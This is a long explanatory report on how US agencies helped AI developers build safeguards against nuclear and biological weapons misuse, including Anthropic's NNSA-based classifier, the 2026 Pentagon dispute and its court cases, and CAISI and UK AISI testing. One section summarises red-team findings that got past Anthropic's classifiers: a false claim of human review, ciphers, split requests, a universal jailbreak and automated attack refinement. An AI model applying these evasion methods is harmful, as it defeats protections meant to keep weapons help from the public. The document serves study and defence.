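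Anthropic reports that the classifier worked well on real conversations, but that when events in the Middle East brought renewed attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news, even though the test had produced no false positives. The arithmetic above assumes that false flags arrive independently and at a steady rate, but a crisis can lead thousands of people to ask similar questions in the same week. If the classifier gets one of these questions wrong, it will probably get many wrong.

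Anthropic handled these false positives with another tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization. An AI system reviews a group of flagged conversations together and summarizes them. A single question about a country's nuclear program might look suspicious, but it is easier to recognize as curiosity about the news when it appears alongside similar questions from the same few days. According to Anthropic, the summaries correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

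The two tools complement each other fairly well. The classifier can use little compute and be somewhat too sensitive if a slower step removes most of its false positives. But the second step reviews only flagged conversations, so it can't recover one that the classifier missed. It could also wrongly dismiss a real attempt to get help with a weapon if the attempt came during a news event and the summary grouped it with conversations about the news.

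Anthropic cites an incident with its own red teamers as evidence that the classifier catches what it should. Some of them were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. It helps that the testers didn't know, because they had no reason to adjust their prompts to the classifier. But they also had no need to hide what they were doing, so their prompts may have been about as easy to recognize as the synthetic ones. Anthropic's post does not describe catching an actual user who was seeking help with a weapon, though such users may be so rare that there were none to catch.

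Anthropic cannot easily measure what share of concerning conversations the classifier detects in real traffic, because that would require finding the ones it missed. Those are so rare that even a large random sample would probably contain none. The company can review flagged conversations to measure how many were flagged correctly, but it has not published that figure.

NNSA's knowledge shaped the rule and the test, but Anthropic seems to have judged mostly by itself whether flags on real conversations were correct. NNSA checked the labels on the synthetic prompts, while Anthropic says that "we ultimately determined" the conversations about the Middle East to be benign. People without a security clearance can recognize a conversation about the news, but a technical question that might touch a critical step in making a weapon is much harder to judge. The privacy concern that led Anthropic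 to invent its test prompts is also a reason not to send real ones to NNSA.

Anthropic reported all of these results itself, both from the test and from deployment. NNSA took part in the test and could presumably have objected to false claims about it, which gives the results on synthetic data some support. The claims about real traffic have no comparable check. Outside researchers could not repeat the test or the deployment work without the indicators.

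### Sharing the method with other companies

When Anthropic offered its approach to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, because any large developer knows how to build a classifier from a list, but NNSA supplied the list and the example prompts and did the checking.

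The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page describes a program to develop a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and ways to reduce the risk, drawing on the Forum's member companies and outside experts in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament. The Forum releases material only after expert review, because publications about AI and nuclear threats may themselves be hazardous. If members have exchanged details of the classifier in private, the public would probably not know.

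The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from January, reports on workshops held during 2025 with experts from both fields. The experts said at the outset that progress was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum therefore left weapons development aside and looked at an earlier stage, the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. The experts considered the most serious outcomes to be the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation.

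According to the update, AI might help with these by piecing together scattered public information to find a facility's weaknesses, helping to plan an attack, or writing convincing messages to deceive the staff. The Forum calls this list preliminary and notes that the same abilities matter for other kinds of infrastructure. Such uses would also be hard for a classifier like Anthropic's to catch. A request for help with a deceptive email may contain nothing about nuclear physics, and the update acknowledges that nuclear knowledge that is harmful in isolation is difficult to identify.

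The Frontier Model Forum goes further and questions how much safeguards on nuclear knowledge can achieve. It argues that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, so it may be better to focus on the physical and computer security of the sites that hold it. Unlike Khlaaf's doubt about whether Claude has secrets to reveal, this argument would apply even to a model that knew a great deal. It is persuasive about terrorists, who would probably have to steal or buy the material, but less so about a state that can produce its own. The update deals with civilian sites and does not try to cover that case.

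The change of subject did not really remove the problem of secrecy either. The update says that this approach can effectively avoid the need for classified weapons knowledge, but later explains that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and threats at nuclear facilities is sensitive or classified. Without that information, AI companies find it hard to design good tests or decide what level of risk is too high. The Forum hopes that nuclear security experts can describe credible threats without revealing sensitive details, and it wants to develop tests that use no classified information. NNSA had done something similar for weapons when it wrote the indicators, but it had a year of classified testing to work from.

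The Forum's partner in the workshops was the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). With the Forum's support, the center published a report by Sarah Case Lackner, a VCDNP senior fellow, and Zaheed Kara, an AI safety researcher. The report follows an attacker from choosing a target through planning to carrying out the attack. Lackner and Kara conclude that the AI and nuclear security communities must both help reduce the risk, but that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community. They also recommend lasting channels of communication between that community and AI developers. The center and the Forum held a meeting and a panel discussion in December 2025. According to VCDNP, the speakers included Kara, by then listed as the Forum's AI safety manager, and an analyst from a police unit on radiological and nuclear terrorism.

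Neither the Forum's January update nor its workstream page names a company that has adopted Anthropic's method. The update links to Anthropic's work in a passage about possible safeguards, such as using classifiers to flag keywords or removing certain information from models. Another developer may be using a similar classifier without saying so, but the public evidence shows only that the Forum knew of the method and considered it an option.

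### Whether NNSA could do this for every developer

Other companies that wanted the same help would have to go to NNSA. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a page about the technology's role in national security, says that NNSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. One agency with all the expertise can apply the same standard to every company, but it can also become a bottleneck. NNSA spent a year on red teaming with Anthropic before it shared the indicators, and then went through repeated rounds of checking. Another developer could presumably save much of that time by starting from the existing indicators, although its models might have different weaknesses.

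The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* states that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The fund committed about $28.4 million to NNSA in an investment that began in December 2025, but part of the money is for wildfire monitoring and for software used in radiological emergencies. The AI part is meant to let the agency build, deploy and test models faster.

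The agency also plans to develop and retain specialists who can evaluate frontier models promptly "at appropriate classification levels", according to the Department of Energy's budget request to Congress, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The document requests about $200 million for Nuclear Threat Science, the program that leads the agency's work on how AI affects weapons of mass destruction, up from $148 million the year before. Most of the program covers other work, such as assessing foreign weapons and running experiments on nuclear materials. But NNSA also promises a "scalable framework" for assessing how AI might help an adversary, which suggests that it expects to examine many models.

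Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 27 to make such evaluations a national program. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs' office, the program would run for seven years and use the national laboratories to test whether advanced models generate sensitive nuclear information or bypass their safeguards. It would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, which would give the government secure access and the technical information it needs.

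The program would also help develop mitigation strategies and technical standards. These could include a common list of indicators, although the announcement does not mention one. A common list would make companies' classifiers easier to compare, because NNSA could run the same hidden test prompts through each of them. But any indicator left off the list would be missing from every company's safeguards.

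## The break between the US government and Anthropic in 2026

No law required NNSA and Anthropic to cooperate on testing Claude or building Anthropic's classifier. In February 2026, the government and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude, an issue unrelated to stopping members of the public from building weapons. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, began reviewing its dealings with the company. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the nuclear tests continued.

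### What the two sides wanted

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* reported that by February 2026, Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which fire without human involvement.

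The Pentagon argued that the military has its own standards for using the tools it buys. It is often unclear what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and officials did not want to settle each case with a private company. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a Pentagon statement saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no role in operational decisions.

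The two sides also disagree about what they said at a January meeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a defense official's account, in which the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

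### The February order and the designation

Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered all agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from adversarial countries, such as China's Huawei. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, terms that sound close to what Anthropic had asked for.

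Hegseth said at first that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal notice was narrower and, according to Amodei, applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth had signed the formal decision on March 3, and the department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days.

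An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the President had directed. The spokesperson did not mention the classifier or the testing of Claude, or say when the review would end.

### The court cases

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. The company challenged the designations in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

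| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit (federal appeals court) |
|---|---|---|
| Designation at issue | Under a defense procurement law, Section 3252 | Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2 to 1 |
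| Position in November | Permanent injunction against the government | Request for a rehearing undecided |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that a company enforcing its contract in good faith does neither. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

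The D.C. Circuit interpreted a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

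On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

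The majority's reasoning is in tension with the nuclear work. Training Claude to refuse to help with a nuclear weapon restricts the model in much the same way as training it to refuse a military task. One part of the government had helped Anthropic restrict Claude while another was treating restrictions as a security risk. The two positions are compatible if the government wants strict limits for the public and few for itself, and a company can meet both demands by supplying different versions of its model. But a developer now has to consider whether it could lose its defense business over a restriction that it regards as a safeguard.

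### What happened to the nuclear tests

The public record doesn't show whether NNSA stopped testing Claude, continued, or resumed after a pause. The February order could be read as covering the tests or as exempting them. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge is different from using it for office work, but NNSA would still have been running Anthropic's technology on a government system. The six-month phase-out might have allowed the tests to continue until late August. The agency had just told a reporter it was reviewing every use of Claude, so it probably paused the tests at least briefly, although no document confirms this.

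The courts seem to have removed the legal obstacle to NNSA's work with Anthropic fairly quickly. NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department, had to follow Trump's order, but on March 26 the California court blocked the government from carrying it out. The designation that still stands belongs to the Defense Department and covers that department's systems and contracts. The contractors that run the national laboratories do some work for the military, and they may still have to keep Claude out of that work.

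However, the injunction did not require anyone to keep working with Anthropic. In a passage published by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the judge wrote that her order "restores the status quo" and left the government free to take any lawful action it could have taken before the dispute. NNSA's partnership with Anthropic was voluntary and the agency could always have ended it, so it could have resumed the tests in April or let them lapse without giving a reason.

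Anthropic's system cards do not show whether the partnership continued after the break. Anthropic called the partnership current in its February card, but published that card shortly before the break. The April card, for Claude Mythos Preview, covers only chemical and biological weapons in its section on weapons evaluations. It was the first card published under Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect three days before Trump's order, so Anthropic had probably decided on the narrower scope before the break.

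In February, Anthropic still relied on its partners to assess chemical weapons risks, but by April it had asked two experts in chemical weapons defense to red team the new model. It could recruit nuclear experts in the same way, as OpenAI did for o1, but they could not use classified knowledge on its behalf. If NNSA stopped testing and Anthropic did not find a replacement, nobody with access to classified nuclear knowledge has checked any Claude model released since.

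Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company might do this to replace a lost partner or because its models had become more capable, so the hiring is weak evidence about NNSA. In-house analysts could make better use of the existing indicators and review flagged conversations, but they could not tell whether the list of indicators was still complete.

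### Other dealings with the government

Other agencies continued to work with Anthropic after the February order. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a New York Times report that the company would probably keep supplying models to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. The intelligence agencies did not have enough of the newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The contract then being finalized barred the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly left out the "any lawful use" clause that had derailed the earlier talks.

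Intelligence agencies also used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's own classified systems. An official told the Associated Press that the model had found some within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*).

Both projects gave an agency something it needed for its own work. NNSA benefits less directly from testing Claude, because the main benefit goes to the public, and pausing the tests would not have caused any visible failure. An agency would find it harder to ask the White House for an exception on those grounds, which may be why the public knows of an arrangement for the NSA but not for NNSA. NNSA could also have made one quietly.

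Relations worsened again on June 12, when the administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and its more restricted version for general use, Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The directive came ten days after Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of new models. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards that worked only in limited cases. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the directive, arguing that the models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good".

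A White House official gave a different account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying the government had never wanted this to happen but "our hands were tied". The White House had been leading efforts to repair relations after the Pentagon dispute. Axios attributes the directive partly to personality clashes and partly to a government struggling to keep up with the technology. Anthropic then irritated officials further by publicly dismissing a report from Amazon and enlisting a cybersecurity expert the administration considered a "radical Democrat".

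Anthropic restored access to both models on June 30, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the episode on the lack of standard procedures and shared facts, and thinks it left trust between the government and AI companies low. NNSA and Anthropic did have a working procedure, but they could use it only as long as people above them, who had other concerns, allowed it.

### What Anthropic keeps and what it could lose

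Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the order did not require Anthropic to stop using what the government had given it. The company already had NNSA's indicators, the classifier and the synthetic prompts with their checked labels, and it could use them on its own computers without the agency's help. Anthropic has not announced that it switched the classifier off. If NNSA's help did end, the safeguard would have worked about as well immediately afterward, and users would probably have noticed no change.

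The loss would come gradually. NNSA based its indicators partly on a year of testing that began with Claude 3 Sonnet. Later models can do much longer and more complicated tasks, so they may be able to help with parts of a weapons program that the first testers had no reason to list. Unless NNSA tested those models, Anthropic could only guess which indicators to add.

Anthropic would also find it hard to notice the list going out of date. Suppose the classifier catches 94.8% of concerning conversations on subjects the list covers, as it did in the test, and none on other subjects. If the list covers 90% of concerning conversations, the classifier catches about 85% of them overall. If coverage falls to 75%, it catches about 71%. (The coverage figures are invented.) Rerunning the old test prompts would still give 94.8%, because they came from the same list.

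Anthropic can write new prompts, but it would have to label them without NNSA checking the labels. It could also lose contact with people with clearances who know the project. An engineer who sees a puzzling technical conversation may be able to ask such a person whether its general topic matters, even if the answer has to be vague. Officials change jobs, and their successors would have to learn how the classifier works before they could give useful advice.

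NNSA would also lose out if Anthropic stopped cooperating, because it needs the company's help to get each new model onto a secure system. The agency could still test the public version with unclassified questions, but it would find out much less about what a weapons builder might learn from Claude.

A legal mandate could make the channel harder to cut off. The bill from Representatives Jacobs and Maloy would give the testing of advanced models its own basis in law, so a president angry with a company could not end the tests as easily. But the nuclear classifier depended on officials writing a good list of indicators and spending months correcting a company's labels. That work is harder to require by law than access to a model.

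## Government testing of AI models for biological risk

NNSA deals with nuclear and radiological weapons, so a developer that wants government help with biology would mostly go to CAISI at the Commerce Department in the United States, or to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Both have tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and told the companies how users could get around them. But a safeguard also needs a rule for deciding which biological questions are dangerous, and NNSA's risk indicators provided such a rule for nuclear weapons. The public accounts of the biological work are mostly about ways around the safeguards, with much less about how to decide which questions are dangerous.

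### The 2024 plan for classified tests

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) would cover biological and chemical risks, among others, while the Energy Department would cover nuclear risks.

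The White House memorandum had much more developed plans for testing models for nuclear risk than for biological risk. It gave NNSA 120 days to work toward a system for testing models quickly, in classified and unclassified settings, using Restricted Data and classified threat information. The Energy Department had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it.

CAISI had 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. It would check, among other things, whether the models could speed up the development of biological weapons, and would tell the developer about any risks and possible remedies. Its instructions for these tests do not mention classified information.

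A separate passage on classified biological tests mostly called for planning. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI had 210 days to write a roadmap for the tests. The Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities. The government was still planning the kind of classified testing for biology that NNSA had been doing with Claude since April.

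The roadmap had to address the risk that people would misconstrue officials' tests as "offensive capability development", a problem that hardly arises for nuclear weapons. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons, so NNSA's staff can ask questions about them as part of their ordinary work. But the country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of biological weapons. A government laboratory where experts try to plan a biological attack with an AI model could look to other countries like the beginning of a weapons program.

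Homeland Security was supposed to contribute information about threats, help judge which classified tests were feasible, and help interpret the results. Its advice would have gone to other agencies, and developers would presumably have heard the conclusions from CAISI, the government's main contact for telling companies about serious risks. CAISI also had to issue general guidance on measuring biological risks and preventing misuse. Even if the agencies had carried out the whole plan, developers could have expected findings and recommendations, but not necessarily a list of warning signs to build into a classifier.

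The deadlines for the roadmap and the pilot project fell in May and July 2025, after President Trump took office. The agencies had to send the roadmap to the President's national security adviser, so they could have finished it without the public knowing.

### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

In June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change calls the old memorandum outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

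The public text of the new memorandum does not mention biological or nuclear weapons, and it has no equivalent of Biden's instructions on testing models for them. NNSA can test models without a presidential instruction, as it did before October 2024. Classified biological testing was at an earlier stage and probably depended more on Biden's instructions, because three agencies had to agree on a plan and one of them had to build something new.

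The new memorandum gives the Energy and War Departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The partners may share threat intelligence and run joint red-team exercises. However, the stated purpose is to protect American AI technology, including from "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs. An agency might use such a partnership to discuss biological weapons, but the text does not call for this. Trump also promised a classified annex by early September, which could contain instructions on biology.

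Another provision requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements" and for sharing threat intelligence. The government could therefore keep testing a company's models while refusing to buy them, which may matter to Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon.

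### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is known for measurement and technical standards, so it needs help from other agencies to judge weapons risks. In November 2024, CAISI formed a taskforce, which it chairs, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, who came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health.

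Members of the TRAINS taskforce agreed to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red teaming on subjects including chemical and biological security. Some of them work for agencies that hold classified information about biological threats. But TRAINS is an arrangement among agencies, and NIST's announcement does not describe the taskforce passing anything to developers.

TRAINS continued after the change of administration and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. A month later, Trump rescinded the memorandum that the taskforce was meant to put into practice. The public text of the rescission does not abolish the taskforce.

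CAISI's agreements with companies have a separate basis. In May 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are also "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI could therefore keep testing Anthropic's models after the February order, at least until May, but much less is publicly known about whether NNSA kept testing them.

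CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Developers often gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from the TRAINS agencies take part.

These are most of the elements of NNSA's tests, so CAISI and its partners could probably run a classified biological test. The total of 40 does not show how many of the evaluations were about biology or used classified information. After a classified test, CAISI would face the same limits as NNSA on what it could tell the developer.

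### How the institutes tested Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) is the most detailed public account of what a developer received from government. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop users from getting past Claude's safeguards. The tests covered models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

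Anthropic does not mention biology in the post, but the tests almost certainly covered it, since biological weapons were the main concern behind Opus 4's third-level protections.

The government testers found a number of weaknesses:

- A false statement that a human had already reviewed the content could get it past the classifiers entirely.
- Testers could disguise harmful requests with ciphers or substituted characters, or break them into harmless-looking pieces.
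- One universal jailbreak (a method that works for many different requests) evaded the usual detection so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just fixing that one flaw.
- The testers built an automated system that kept improving its attacks, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic says it fixed the first weakness and used the other findings to improve its safeguards. It was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. A finding about ciphers reveals nothing secret about biology, so the institutes could speak far more freely than NNSA could.

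Anthropic also gave the testers versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully protected, details of how the safeguards worked, and the classifier's scores as they tried each attack. It shared its detailed content policies too, including "specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria". Anthropic had written these policies itself, and the two governments checked how well the safeguards enforced them. In the nuclear project, the government wrote the list of warning signs and gave it to Anthropic.

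The tests therefore show more about jailbreaks than about gaps in the rule. A skilled tester can find a disguise that gets a prohibited question past the safeguards, but testers who work from the company's own list may never think to try a dangerous question that the rule omits, which a user could ask without a jailbreak.

The institutes had seen Anthropic's list of prohibited requests, so they could have told the company about gaps in it. Anthropic writes that they brought national security expertise in areas such as intelligence analysis, and helped identify where its threat models (its accounts of how someone might cause harm) needed more evidence. This might have included advice on biology, but Anthropic does not say that the institutes used classified information or added anything to the list.

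### OpenAI's work with the institutes and Los Alamos

OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. According to LLMBase's summary of the post, *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, which a skilled attacker could have combined to take control remotely. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, as part of a continuing collaboration.

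OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in biology, which led OpenAI to activate stronger safeguards, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. So a British agency was testing an American company's biological safeguards at about the time they first became necessary.

OpenAI used its own experts to help decide what those safeguards should catch. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check the company's evaluation data. A biologist who knows the published literature can recognize many dangerous requests, but may not know which steps past weapons programs failed at or what intelligence agencies have seen terrorists attempt.

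Developers also have to make such judgments about real users. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had shut down multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

OpenAI has also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. In 2024 they announced an evaluation of how AI models that handle images and sound as well as text might help non-experts create a biological threat. Los Alamos called the planned evaluation the first of its kind. Erick LeBrun, a research scientist there, said the possible dangers remained "largely unexplored" and described the work as a step toward a framework for evaluating current and future models.

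OpenAI later wrote that it had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory "to study AI's role in wet lab settings", where people handle biological materials. In the same passage, OpenAI mentions investing in studies that test whether novices can complete harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. It gives no results there and does not say whether the Los Alamos work was a study of this kind.

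A study that uses harmless tasks would not need classified knowledge. If novices succeed at an ordinary laboratory procedure with a model's help and fail without it, the model can pass on practical skill. That result would help OpenAI decide how strong its safeguards should be. It would help less in deciding which conversations a classifier should flag, because many of those conversations would look like requests for help with ordinary laboratory work.

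### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) three days before he replaced Biden's memorandum. The order created the classified benchmark and voluntary testing of new models. The benchmark assesses only "advanced cyber capabilities", broadly a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement.

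The order does not mention biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a model's status depends on its cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore not qualify as a covered frontier model. The order puts officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the testing. It gives no named role to the Energy Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, though "other agencies" can join in where appropriate.

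However, the strongest models tend to be good at both hacking and biology. A company that submits a model for its hacking ability could also let CAISI test it for biological risk before release, under their existing agreement. The order neither requires nor prevents this.

The White House finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September. CBS News found it unclear what standards the companies had to meet. The government and the companies do not have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and called the process "productive".

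Only companies that take part will see the details of the final White House framework, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of it and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report relayed in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House accepted their request to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development.

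But a company could know the procedure without knowing exactly what its model must do to cross the threshold. Under the order, the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". An assessment might give only a verdict on a model, or it might also explain which abilities caused concern. Officials have a reason to withhold the benchmark's questions and answers, because a company that had them could train its model to avoid crossing the threshold.

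The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and applies it, so nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It recommends using federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and technical staff, as independent assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal could also work for classified tests of AI models for biological risk if the centers had the right specialists.

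### The request to keep new models from UK AISI

UK AISI nearly lost its early access to American models in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with it until the US government had tested them, Politico reported on September 24. The request, which was unrelated to biology, came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which summarized the Politico report. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models, and that it had applied this policy to every new frontier model.

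A British official confirmed to Bloomberg what Politico had reported, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 by then. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, had told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute had no access to it, and Anthropic said the model was available only to a group of US organizations. De Zoete also said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is compatible with the American official's account if the US government had tested it first.

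The request was for a delay and did not prohibit British testing. But safeguard tests are most useful before release, when the developer can still fix a problem without exposing users to it, and a long US review could have used up that time. UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards, so a policy meant to protect American computer systems could have weakened an unrelated defense against biological weapons.

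The administration reversed the policy in October. The Telegraph reported the change on October 11, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation of models. When a reporter asked how long the agreement would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any outcome will last.

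### Whether biology has anything like the nuclear list

The arrangements for biology differ from NNSA's work mainly in what the developer gets back.

| Arrangement | Who tests or judges | Classified knowledge | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic (nuclear) | NNSA | Yes | Risk indicators, checked labels and general findings |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Allowed, but use in biology unclear | Weaknesses in its safeguards |
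| UK AISI's tests | UK AISI | Unclear | Weaknesses in its safeguards |
| OpenAI and Los Alamos | The laboratory and OpenAI | Unclear, and perhaps unnecessary | Evidence about help with laboratory work |
| Executive Order 14409 (cyber) | National Security Agency | Yes | An assessment, where officials think it appropriate |

None of these public accounts describes a government giving a developer a list of biological risk indicators. Hersman writes that for biological risks, "pre-established mechanisms for government-industry information sharing do not exist". She contrasts this with cybersecurity, where attacks are common and organizations have regular ways of sharing at least unclassified information.

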